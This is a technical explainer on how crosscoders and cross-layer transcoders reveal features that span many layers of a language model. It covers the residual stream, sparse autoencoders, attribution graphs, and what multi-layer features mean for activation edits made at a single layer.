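# Cross-layer features in language models and what they imply for interventions at a single layer

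## Layers, the residual stream and features

A large language model converts text into vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen, before predicting the next word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those vectors represent and how the layers compute with them. One of their main tools is the sparse dictionary, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few recognisable components. They usually train a separate dictionary for each layer, but more recently they have also trained two kinds of dictionary on many layers at once. Crosscoders describe several layers with one shared set of components, while cross-layer transcoders have components that help to predict the output of many layers.

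Many components these newer dictionaries learn seem to span much of a model's depth. This matters for safety because researchers often edit a model's activity at one layer to change what it does, for instance to make it refuse a dangerous request. If what they want to change spans twenty layers, the edit may miss a good part of it, depending on how layers pass information to one another.

### One running sum

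Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which is learned during training. Each layer then applies an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The MLP block processes each position separately, passing its vector through a wide row of nonlinear units, or neurons. Each block adds its output to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream.

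In a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ is the output of the attention block in layer $k$, and $m_k$ is the output of the MLP in that layer. The formula omits layer normalisation, which rescales each block's input and is close to linear for any fixed input.

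*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) works out many of the consequences of this sum. Every block reads from the stream through one linear map and writes back through another, so layer 30 can read what layer 3 wrote without relying on the 26 layers in between. Multiplying the output weights of layer 3 by the input weights of layer 30 gives what the paper calls virtual weights, which measure how much the later layer picks up the earlier layer's output. Information stays in the stream until some block writes its negative. Some neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, which hints that they remove information to clear space.

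Space in the residual stream is scarce. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the MLP neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

### Features as directions, and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or a request being harmful. Because blocks communicate through linear maps, a model can conveniently store a feature as a direction in the stream. If the unit vector $d$ is that direction, the dot product $d \cdot h$ measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a positive multiple of $d$ to the stream strengthens it. The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent features this way. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation, because some features occupy curved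 or multi-dimensional shapes instead of single directions.

These feature directions need not line up with the residual stream's individual coordinates. If we rotate the stream and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. Looking at the coordinates one at a time is therefore not enough to find the features.

According to the superposition hypothesis, models store many more features than they have dimensions. This is possible because a space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Features stored this way interfere with each other somewhat, but the interference stays tolerable as long as only a few are active on any one token. Superposition would explain why single neurons so often respond to several unrelated concepts. The evidence for it is indirect,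 though. Barez and colleagues note that neurons with mixed meanings can arise without superposition, and that dictionaries can find interpretable components even where there is none.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the separate features at one place in the model. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ from $z$:

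$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero on any given token. Some later variants drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest entries. Each entry of $z$ is called a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector, the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. Training uses no labels, so researchers (or another language model) work out afterwards what a latent responds to by reading the texts that activate it most.

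A latent belongs to the dictionary and may not correspond to a feature of the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights, and paired their latents by similarity. Only 42% of the latents had a proper counterpart in the other dictionary. Some of the unmatched latents still had good explanations, so they were not just noise. But a latent whose presence depends on the random seed is weak evidence about how the model divides up its representations.

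### Why one dictionary per layer repeats itself

The stream after layer 11 is the stream after layer 10 plus two more outputs, so SAEs at neighbouring layers train on very similar vectors. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in two open models, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B, by fitting a linear map with a constant term from an earlier layer's activations to a later layer's. The map explained much of the later layer's variance even when the two were several layers apart, though it explained less as the distance grew. Each SAE uses part of its capacity to relearn what the map already predicts.

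Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared SAEs at adjacent layers of GPT-2 small, each with 24,576 latents. They found near-duplicate latents for panic in six consecutive layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between adjacent layers. The automatic labels hid the repetition, since one latent was labelled "instances of the word 'panic'" and another was given a phrase about urgency or crisis.

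Duplicates also clutter any diagram of the computation. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) give a hypothetical case in which two features persist through five layers and combine midway to form a third, which is present in the last three layers. Per-layer SAEs would need 13 latents to describe this, while an ideal crosscoder would need three. Most of the arrows joining the 13 latents would only show a feature causing itself.

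The panic example may not be typical, because studies differ on how common such persistence is. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, cite earlier work suggesting that most features in the stream stay relatively unchanged across layers. Yet Balcells and colleagues, using a correlation threshold of 0.95, found that more than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, and about 80% in the later layers. When Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched latents in Gemma 2 by their weights, almost no pairs in the early layers had the same meaning, and matches became common only after about the tenth layer. They attribute this mainly to uneven sparsity among the early SAEs, which is a property of the dictionaries rather than of Gemma.

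Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on residual stream vectors from every layer, expecting latents to switch on at some depth and stay on. Many latents were active at several layers over millions of tokens, but on any one token a latent was often active at just one layer. Using a learned linear map to bring the layers into a common coordinate system changed these results little.

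### Two kinds of edit

An edit is an intervention that removes, adds or rescales a direction in a model's activations while the model runs. Its effect depends on where it is applied as well as on the direction. Replacing $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell - (d \cdot h_\ell)\,d$ removes a feature with direction $d$ from the residual stream after layer $\ell$. This takes out everything that the embedding and all blocks so far have written along $d$. Replacing $m_\ell$ with $m_\ell - (d \cdot m_\ell)\,d$ removes the feature from the output of one MLP and leaves every other contribution in the stream.

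Suppose the MLPs in layers 5, 6 and 7 write 2, 3 and 1 units along $d$, and nothing else writes along it. Removing $d$ from the stream after layer 6 takes out 5 units, and layer 7 then adds its 1 unit, unless the edit has changed what layer 7 computes. Removing $d$ from the output of layer 6's MLP takes out 3 units and leaves the other 3 for later layers to read. Neither edit affects the computation in earlier blocks, which have already read the feature and may have written its consequences along other directions or at other token positions.

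Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, studied the narrower kind of edit in the small model Pythia-160M. They trained one SAE on the stream after layer 7, one on the output of layer 8's MLP and one on the stream after layer 8. They looked for triples in which a latent already in the stream and a latent in the MLP's output together predicted a latent in the resulting stream. For each candidate triple, they deleted only the MLP latent's contribution. In 38,125 of 262,735 triples, the resulting latent shifted by at least two of its own standard deviations. In 88% of those cases, neither source latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the resulting latent's. In a partial check on the larger Gemma-3-4B, the figure was 54%. Comparing decoder directions is therefore an unreliable way to find which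 contributions an edit should target.

In a smaller experiment, Droste and colleagues instead deleted the latent from the incoming stream, and the MLP's output latent changed strongly in 3,765 of 4,096 pairs. These were the highest-ranked pairs, so the proportion is weak evidence about typical ones, but the result shows that an edit to the stream can also change what the next block writes.

### Four mechanisms behind one appearance

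If the dictionaries for layers 5 to 15 all contain a latent for harmful requests, and these latents fire on the same texts, at least four mechanisms could produce the pattern. These mechanisms respond differently to an edit.

The simplest cross-layer feature is a relay. Layer 5 writes the feature, the stream carries it upward, and no later block adds to it. Removing it from the stream just after layer 5 then removes it for every layer above. A pure relay should keep the same direction throughout and make up a shrinking share of the stream, because stream vectors grow longer with depth, as Lawson and colleagues confirmed. In a crosscoder trained on an 18-layer model, however, Lindsey and colleagues found that most latents changed direction substantially from layer to layer, even where they remained strong. They concluded that the stream does not just passively relay these features, and suggested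 that MLPs may change the direction of many of them but otherwise pass them along essentially unaltered.

With amplification, layer 5 again produces the feature, but later layers read it and write more of it, so its strength grows over several layers. Removing the feature right after layer 5 leaves the later layers nothing to amplify, whereas editing the output of one amplifying MLP only weakens the feature.

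Several layers might also build the feature jointly. The MLP in layer 6 receives the same stream as the MLP in layer 5, plus whatever layer 5 has just added. To the extent that layer 6 doesn't use that addition, the two layers work in parallel, like halves of one wider layer. Lindsey and colleagues describe them as "almost parallel branches" and call the arrangement cross-layer superposition. They think it is natural in a model that has more layers than its computation has steps. In this case, an edit to the stream between the two layers removes only layer 5's share of the feature, and layer 6 still adds its own. Cross-layer superposition can look just like amplification, since both make a feature grow gradually with depth. Lindsey and colleagues say that telling them apart would take a closer analysis of the circuit.

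An apparent cross-layer feature may instead be a chain of different features that tend to occur together. In GPT-2 small, Balcells and colleagues traced a layer-2 latent for "evidence" in any sense, whether legal, economic or scientific, to a layer-4 latent that responds to evidence in court. They also found a layer-2 latent for Estonia that almost never fired unless two layer-1 latents did, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. A crosscoder counts representations in different layers as one feature if they activate on the same inputs, so it could represent a tightly correlated chain as a single latent. Removing an early feature in the chain after the next layer has read it would leave the later feature in place. Correlations alone cannot reveal such a chain. When Balcells and colleagues ran ablations, correlation was only weakly related to causal effect.

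These mechanisms can mix, so a feature might be relayed over one stretch of layers and amplified over another. It is also not obvious what should count as the same feature in two places. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) points out that comparisons of decoder vectors, activation patterns, effects on the model's output and written explanations can disagree.

### Three positions

One view is that when a feature appears at many layers, several of them are writing it, so an edit at one layer is only partial. In the crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues trained, many latents had long decoder vectors at most or all layers. Barez and colleagues also caution that finding one direction that steers refusal does not show that the direction captures everything the model uses to represent refusal.

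A more sceptical view is that latents appear to span many layers largely because of how researchers train the dictionaries. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) found in *fmxcoders* that standard crosscoder latents have decoder vectors of similar length at all eight layers studied, but the average latent's activation depends on only about two of them. On this view, the number of layers a latent appears to span is poor evidence about the model, and by itself gives little reason to think that single-layer edits fall short.

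Even if a feature does span several layers, a single-layer edit may still work. If later layers relay or amplify what they read, an edit just after the source layer affects all of them. Even when several layers build a feature jointly, an edit may work if it comes after most of the writing and before the layers that act on the feature. Whether such a point exists for a given behaviour has to be tested, and self-repair, in which later layers compensate for what an edit removed, makes this harder to determine.

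## How crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders work

A latent in a crosscoder or a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has one activation and several decoder vectors, one for each layer it writes to. A crosscoder usually reconstructs the residual stream, which holds everything the model has written so far, while a CLT predicts the output of each MLP, which holds only what that MLP adds. A long decoder vector at layer 10 of a crosscoder may therefore reflect something an earlier layer wrote, whereas in a CLT it represents part of what the layer 10 MLP adds.

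### One activation for several layers

Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced the crosscoder, start from an SAE and give it a separate encoder matrix and a separate decoder matrix for each layer in a chosen set. For each token, the encoder multiplies every layer's activation vector by that layer's matrix, adds up the results, and applies a single bias and a single ReLU:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,z + b^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}$$

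The vector $z$ has no layer index, so each latent has one activation per token, and every layer's reconstruction uses that same activation. Latent $i$ contributes $z_i\,d_i^{\ell}$ to layer $\ell$, where $d_i^{\ell}$ is its decoder vector for that layer. The direction and length of this vector can change from layer to layer. With only one layer in the set, the formulas reduce to those of an ordinary SAE.

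In a made-up example, a latent in a three-layer crosscoder has a bias of −0.2 and decoder vectors of lengths 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4. On one token, its encoder vectors have dot products of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 with the three layers' activation vectors. Adding these to the bias gives 1.0, which is positive, so the latent's activation is 1.0 and it adds vectors of lengths 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4 to the three reconstructions. On a token where the dot products are half as large, the activation is 0.4 and the lengths are 0.4, 0.32 and 0.16.

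A crosscoder latent contributes to the reconstruction of each layer in the same proportions on every token. If a feature appears at layer 5 in one text and only at layer 15 in another, the crosscoder would need two latents to represent it well, because a single latent would fit both cases badly.

If the encoder contributions had been 1.2, 0 and 0, the activation would still be 1.0 and the three reconstructions would be the same, but the latent would depend only on the first layer. Decoder norms describe which layers a latent writes to, so they can't be used to tell which layers it reads from.

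A crosscoder can use activations from points other than the residual stream after each layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), for example, uses 17 points before and after the attention and MLP blocks of a small model that writes children's stories. Researchers also use crosscoders to compare two models, with activations taken from both.

### What the training loss charges for

Lindsey and colleagues train the crosscoder to minimise

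$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert h_\ell - \hat h_\ell \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i z_i \Big(\sum_{\ell} \lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert\Big)$$

The first term sums the reconstruction errors across all layers. Activation vectors can be far longer at some layers than at others, and those layers would dominate the sum, so Lindsey and colleagues first rescale each layer's activations separately. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, do the same for the multi-layer dictionaries they trained on Google's Gemma 3 models. After rescaling, a decoder norm measures how strong a latent is relative to the usual size of activations at that layer.

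The second term is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies each activation by the latent's decoder norms. Without the norms, training could halve every activation and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Some SAEs prevent this by fixing every decoder vector at length 1. In a crosscoder, the lengths have to vary because they indicate how strongly a latent is present at each layer.

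The penalty on the latent in the example is 1.0 × (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.4) = 2.2, before multiplying by $\lambda$. Another option is to join its three decoder vectors end to end and penalize the length of the result. This concatenated norm is $\sqrt{1.0^2 + 0.8^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 1.34$. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that it might seem more natural, but they give two reasons for preferring the sum.

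One reason is that the sum allows a fair comparison with per-layer SAEs. Three separate SAEs whose latents had the same activation and decoder lengths would also have a total penalty of 2.2. With the concatenated norm, the crosscoder's penalty would be 1.34 for the same reconstruction, so it could reach a lower loss just by spreading latents over layers.

The other reason is that the sum allows latents that belong to one layer or one model. With the sum, each additional layer adds its full norm to the penalty, whereas with the concatenated norm it adds less. When Lindsey and colleagues compared two models, the sum produced a mixture of shared and model-specific latents, while the concatenated norm tended to produce only shared ones. However, the concatenated norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of latents active across the whole model. Lindsey and colleagues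 suggest it for uses where neither reason matters.

Many later crosscoders have no norm penalty at all. Demou and colleagues use BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations across a batch of tokens, an average of 64 per token, and sets the rest to zero. Their standard crosscoders are trained only to minimise reconstruction error. This changes how to interpret a decoder norm, because a long decoder vector at a given layer no longer has to reduce the error there by enough to offset the amount it would add to the summed penalty.

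A crosscoder with $F$ latents on $L$ layers has about as many weights as $L$ separate SAEs with $F$ latents each, and takes about as much computation to train, even though the layers share the same latents.

### When a latent's value becomes available

The basic crosscoder is acausal, meaning that its latents read from all the layers they help to reconstruct, including the later ones. A researcher therefore can't compute a latent's activation until the model has run through every layer in the set. To remove the latent's contribution at layer 3 of an 18-layer model, the researcher has to run the whole model, compute the latent, then run the model again with the change. The edit alters the later layers, which changes the value the latent would have on the second run.

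An acausal latent can still be a good summary of what happens across the layers. But its activation depends partly on layer 18, so it can't be a step in the computation that produces layer 18's activations.

A weakly causal crosscoder restricts which layers each latent reads from. In the version that Lindsey and colleagues tested, each latent reads from one layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and all later ones. McDougall and colleagues use the same rule so that latents cannot use information from later layers to encode earlier activations. They trained weakly causal crosscoders for five sizes of Gemma 3, each on four layers between about 25% and 85% of the way through the model. With this restriction, Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoders needed three to four times as many latents to perform as well as acausal ones.

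In a strictly causal dictionary, each latent predicts only activations that come later in the computation than those it reads. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) meets this condition because each latent reads the residual stream just before an MLP and predicts the outputs of that MLP and later ones.

| Dictionary | Each latent reads | Each latent helps to reproduce | Its value is available |
|---|---|---|---|
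| SAE | one layer | the same layer | at that layer |
| Acausal crosscoder | all layers in the set | all layers in the set | after the last layer in the set |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | one layer | that layer and later ones | at that layer |
| Per-layer transcoder | the input of one MLP | the output of that MLP | before that MLP runs |
| CLT | the input of one MLP | the outputs of that MLP and later ones | before that MLP runs |

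A strictly causal dictionary cannot reproduce the output of an attention block, because the dictionary processes one token position at a time while attention brings in information from other positions. Lindsey and colleagues considered several workarounds, including using strictly causal latents only for the MLPs and treating attention as a fixed linear operation on any given prompt. Later work with CLTs takes this approach.

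### From thirteen latents to three

Reading from a single layer lets these dictionaries simplify a diagram of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with the hypothetical circuit mentioned earlier, in which the MLPs in two successive layers combine features 1 and 2 into feature 3, perhaps by checking that both are present. Representing this circuit takes 13 latents in per-layer SAEs but only three in an ideal crosscoder.

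In the diagram with 13 latents, ten arrows would connect a latent to its own copy in the next layer. Another four would show features 1 and 2 producing feature 3, two at each of the two layers where this happens. The crosscoder's diagram would need only two arrows, one to feature 3 from each of features 1 and 2.

Lindsey and colleagues also describe how to trace such an arrow. Suppose latent $i$ reads from layer 10, and latent $j$ reads from layer 1 and writes to every layer after it. If the activation of $i$ depends strongly on what $j$ contributes to the reconstruction of layer 10, the researcher can "hop back" and attribute that activation to $j$ as computed in layer 1. With per-layer SAEs, the researcher would have to trace it back through a chain of near-identical latents.

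Lindsey and colleagues warn that the causal description this shortcut gives probably differs from what the model actually does. The residual stream may have carried the feature unchanged from layer 1 to layer 10, or the layers in between may have rewritten it at each step. The diagram with three latents looks the same in both cases. It also omits that two MLPs helped produce feature 3, and such details determine whether an edit at one layer is enough.

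A crosscoder on the residual stream also doesn't explain how an MLP turns one layer's latents into the next layer's. In the standard crosscoders studied in *Interactions between crosscoder features*, the latent with the largest effect on an MLP neuron supplied on average only 30% of the total size of the latents' inputs to that neuron. Keeping only that latent at each neuron retained about 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered. Each neuron therefore combines inputs from many latents, and its nonlinear function mixes their effects. Transcoders avoid this problem by replacing the MLP's neurons with latents.

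### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output from a few active latents. Training one independently for each layer produces a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs). *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the transcoders for all layers together and lets each latent write to later layers as well as its own.

Let $x_\ell$ be the residual stream as it enters the MLP of layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ the output of that MLP. The latents that belong to layer $\ell$ have activations

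$$z^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x_\ell\big)$$

and the CLT predicts each MLP's output by adding up what the latents of that layer and of all earlier layers write to it:

$$\hat m_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,z^{k}$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Each latent has its own learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.4 gives 0 and an input of 0.6 gives 0.6. An ordinary ReLU would output 0.4 for the first input, so JumpReLU can remove weak activations that ReLU would keep, without shrinking strong ones.

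The matrix $W^{k \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}$ holds the decoder vectors that layer $k$'s latents use to write to layer $\ell$. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer model whose first layer has no MLP, which leaves 17 layers to predict. A latent in the first of these 17 layers has 17 decoder vectors, a latent in the last has one, and the whole CLT needs 153 decoder matrices. The number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers, and so does the computation unless the software skips inactive latents. McDougall and colleagues trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

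Because all the latents train together, those in layer 10 only have to supply the part of that layer's output that earlier latents don't already predict. A CLT's decoder norms therefore depend on how it splits each layer's output among latents. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the MLPs in layers 5, 6 and 7 write 2, 3 and 1 units along one direction. If a single latent with activation 1 represents this feature, its decoder norms in a crosscoder on the stream are 2, 5 and 6 (before any rescaling of layers), since the stream accumulates what the MLPs write. In a CLT they are 2, 3 and 1. If only layer 5 writes the feature and the stream carries it forward, the norms are 2, 2 and 2 in the crosscoder and 2, 0 and 0 in the CLT.

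A CLT can therefore separate a feature that the stream merely relays from one that several MLPs write, which a crosscoder on the stream does less directly. But it doesn't separate amplification from joint computation. In both cases a layer-5 latent can predict what layer 6 writes, whether or not layer 6 needed layer 5's output to write it. And three latents, one in each layer, would reproduce the same three outputs just as well as a single latent. Which description the CLT adopts depends on its training loss:

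$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert m_\ell - \hat m_\ell \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\lVert D_i^{\ell} \rVert\, z_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $D_i^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of latent $i$ in layer $\ell$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings the researcher chooses. The function tanh rises almost in proportion to small inputs and levels off at 1 for large ones. Once a latent is clearly active, making it stronger adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the penalty approximately counts active latents. Ameisen and colleagues use the concatenated norm, which penalizes one shared latent less than three separate ones. Lindsey and colleagues had argued against using this norm for crosscoders.

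Other design choices can affect a feature's apparent span. McDougall and colleagues trained their CLTs both with and without a skip connection, a learned linear map from each MLP's input to the CLT's prediction of that MLP's output. If a later MLP only copies or rotates what it reads, the linear map can account for this without any earlier latent writing to that layer. The same feature might therefore have a shorter span in the CLT with the skip connection, even though Gemma is unchanged.

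Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, replace the JumpReLU penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents per token. For each token, they score every latent in every layer by multiplying its activation before selection by the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors, then keep the highest-scoring latents across the whole model. A latent counts only once toward the limit, however many layers it writes to. On the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, with 360 active latents per token, this method left 27.1% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained. A JumpReLU version left 32.2% unexplained with 452 active latents, and 41% of its latents had stopped firing.

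The budget of active latents was also spread unevenly across layers. Layer 16 had about 14 active latents per token, and the final layer had fewer than one, partly because latents from earlier layers already predict some of what the last layers write. So a layer with few active latents of its own may still write a lot.

### The replacement model

A trained CLT can replace the model's MLPs, and Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model. At each layer, the CLT computes the activations of that layer's latents from the residual stream at the MLP's input. It then replaces the MLP's output with the sum of what those latents and all latents from earlier layers write to that layer. The attention blocks run as before.

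Small errors build up in this arrangement. A poor prediction at layer 2 changes the stream that layer 3 reads, and the CLT then receives activations unlike those it trained on. For the 18-layer model, the largest CLT had 10 million latents, and its replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to leave out easy cases. PLTs with the same total number of latents did worse.

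To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a more exact version called the local replacement model. They again replace the MLPs with the CLT, but they fix the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the layer normalisation denominators at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. At every layer and token position, they also add a constant equal to the MLP's real output minus the CLT's prediction.

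By construction, the local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original model. This would be true even with a badly trained CLT, but the error terms would be larger. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that, for a similar model built from transcoders, the match holds only for the input that supplied the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues compare their local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther from that point.

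So an exact match on the output is not evidence that the latents follow the same steps as the original model. To test whether they do, Ameisen and colleagues changed the original model's activations along the latents' directions and compared the effects on other latents and on the output with those in the local replacement model. The effects generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations.

### Attribution edges

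When attention patterns and normalisation are held fixed, the latents' thresholds are the only nonlinear steps left in the local replacement model. The direct effect of one latent on another's input is therefore linear, so Ameisen and colleagues can write it as a single number. They collect these numbers in an attribution graph for the prompt. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active latents at each position, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. According to Barez and colleagues, many other methods for finding circuits use whole attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes, which are harder to interpret.

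The edge from a source latent $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ to a target latent $t$ in layer $\ell_t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, e_t$$

where $z_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt, $d_s^{\ell}$ is the decoder vector with which it writes to layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J_{\ell \to \ell_t}$ carries what the source writes at layer $\ell$ to the point where the target reads, along the residual stream and through the fixed attention patterns but not through any other MLP. If both latents are at the same token position and we ignore attention and normalisation, each term is just the dot product of a decoder vector with the target's encoder vector.

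For example, a source in layer 3 might have activation 2.0 and a target in layer 6. The source writes to layers 3, 4 and 5 before the target reads, and the three terms in the sum are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. They add up to 0.45, which multiplied by the activation gives an edge weight of 0.9. If the dictionary were a set of PLTs, the same source would write only to layer 3, and its direct edge would have weight 0.6. Separate latents in layers 4 and 5 would have to supply the other 0.3.

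Those extra latents clutter the graph, but their incoming edges can indicate how the layers produce the feature. If layers 4 and 5 amplify it, their latents should receive strong edges from the layer-3 latent. If the three layers build it jointly, the later latents should depend mostly on the same earlier inputs as the layer-3 latent. A CLT that assigns all three writes to one latent doesn't have these edges.

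The weights of all the edges into a latent add up to its input before the threshold is applied, so the graph fully accounts for each latent's activity within the local replacement model. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to the nodes that most influence the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

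In one example, the 18-layer model completes an acronym for a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. The prompt already contains the opening bracket and the N, and the model adds "DAG". The graph in *Circuit Tracing* includes a late latent that promotes tokens containing "DA". Its two largest inputs come directly from layer-1 latents for "digital" (weight 0.098) and "analytics" (0.083). The third largest (0.071) comes from an error term in layer 12, a part of the MLP's output that the CLT failed to explain. The CLT is meant to provide direct edges across many layers, but in this example the unexplained output from a layer in between matters almost as much.

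The graph also doesn't show why attention moved information from one position to another, because the attention patterns are held fixed. The word "National" has little influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends. An edit to the real model can also change attention patterns, causing effects that no edge in the graph represents.

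Even when an edge is accurate, its weight combines writes from several layers. In the imaginary example, the edge would still be 0.9 if all of it came from layer 3. To predict how much of the effect would survive an edit to layer 3's MLP output, a researcher needs the separate terms of the sum and needs to know whether layers 4 and 5 would still write their share once layer 3's was gone.

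## The case that features span many layers

The claim that features span layers has two parts. The first is that the same feature is present in the residual stream at many depths. The second is that several MLPs write the feature, rather than one layer writing it and the stream carrying it to later layers. Crosscoders trained on the stream mostly address the first part, and CLTs the second. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, where researchers introduced both methods. Other groups have since trained their own dictionaries and repeated some of the comparisons.

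### One crosscoder against eighteen autoencoders

The claim goes back to a preliminary research update that Lindsey and colleagues published in October 2024. They trained one acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer language model. For comparison, they trained 18 SAEs, one per layer, with the same coefficient on the sparsity penalty. At each of several compute budgets, they varied the number of latents and the length of training and kept the best combination.

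With the same total number of latents as the 18 SAEs, the crosscoder reached a substantially lower loss. If every layer had its own features, sharing latents between layers would gain nothing, because the crosscoder would need as many latents as all the SAEs combined. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the layers contain a good deal of redundant, linearly correlated structure. The crosscoder describes that structure once, leaving latents for other features.

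The crosscoder used fewer latents than the SAEs, but this did not save computation, because training one crosscoder latent takes as much computation as training 18 SAE latents. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

These two figures roughly indicate how much the layers share. If both methods trained for the same number of steps, a crosscoder that uses twice as much compute in total and 18 times as much per latent must have about one ninth as many latents as the SAEs combined. It would have needed as many latents as the SAEs if the layers shared no features, and one eighteenth as many if every feature appeared at all 18 layers. The number of steps may well have differed, so the estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

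Because the penalty adds up a latent's decoder norms, the loss measures how concisely the latents describe each layer separately. Lindsey and colleagues also measured how concisely they describe the whole model, by counting each active crosscoder latent once, however many layers it wrote to, and adding up the active latents of all 18 SAEs. The crosscoder had a very large advantage by this count, but the count favours crosscoders by design. The comparison of losses is more cautious evidence, and the crosscoder also did better on that measure when the number of latents was equal.

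A crosscoder merges duplicate features across layers during training. In principle, a researcher could get an equally compact set of features by training separate SAEs and then merging latents that fire on the same tokens, but Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be difficult in practice because SAE training is so variable.

### Slow decay and drifting directions

To see how far individual latents extend, which a lower loss doesn't show, Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen latents across the 18 layers, scaling each latent's largest norm to 1. For most latents, the norm peaked at a particular layer and fell in both directions. Some norms fell abruptly, which suggests a feature localized to a few layers. But the decline was often gradual, and many latents had substantial norms at most or even all layers.

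A slow rise before such a peak is stronger evidence that several layers write a feature than a slow decline after it. The decline can occur even if later layers write nothing. Stream vectors usually grow with depth and the crosscoder trains on rescaled activations, so a feature that layer 5 wrote once and no later block touched would have steadily shorter decoder vectors from layer 6 onward. A slow rise is harder to explain by the stream merely carrying a feature forward, because something that fires on the same tokens must already be present in the early layers, and later blocks must add to it. Norms that stay high over many layers also suggest further writing, since the norms of an untouched feature would shrink.

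The directions of decoder vectors are further evidence that features span many layers. Lindsey and colleagues compared each latent's decoder vectors at different layers. In one example, the latent's direction changed over about the same distance as its norm decayed. In another, the direction stayed fairly stable wherever the latent was strong. In a third, the latent stayed strong throughout the model while its direction changed rapidly. In a random sample of 36 latents, most directions were much more stable than expected by chance, but they drifted substantially even between layers where the norm remained high.

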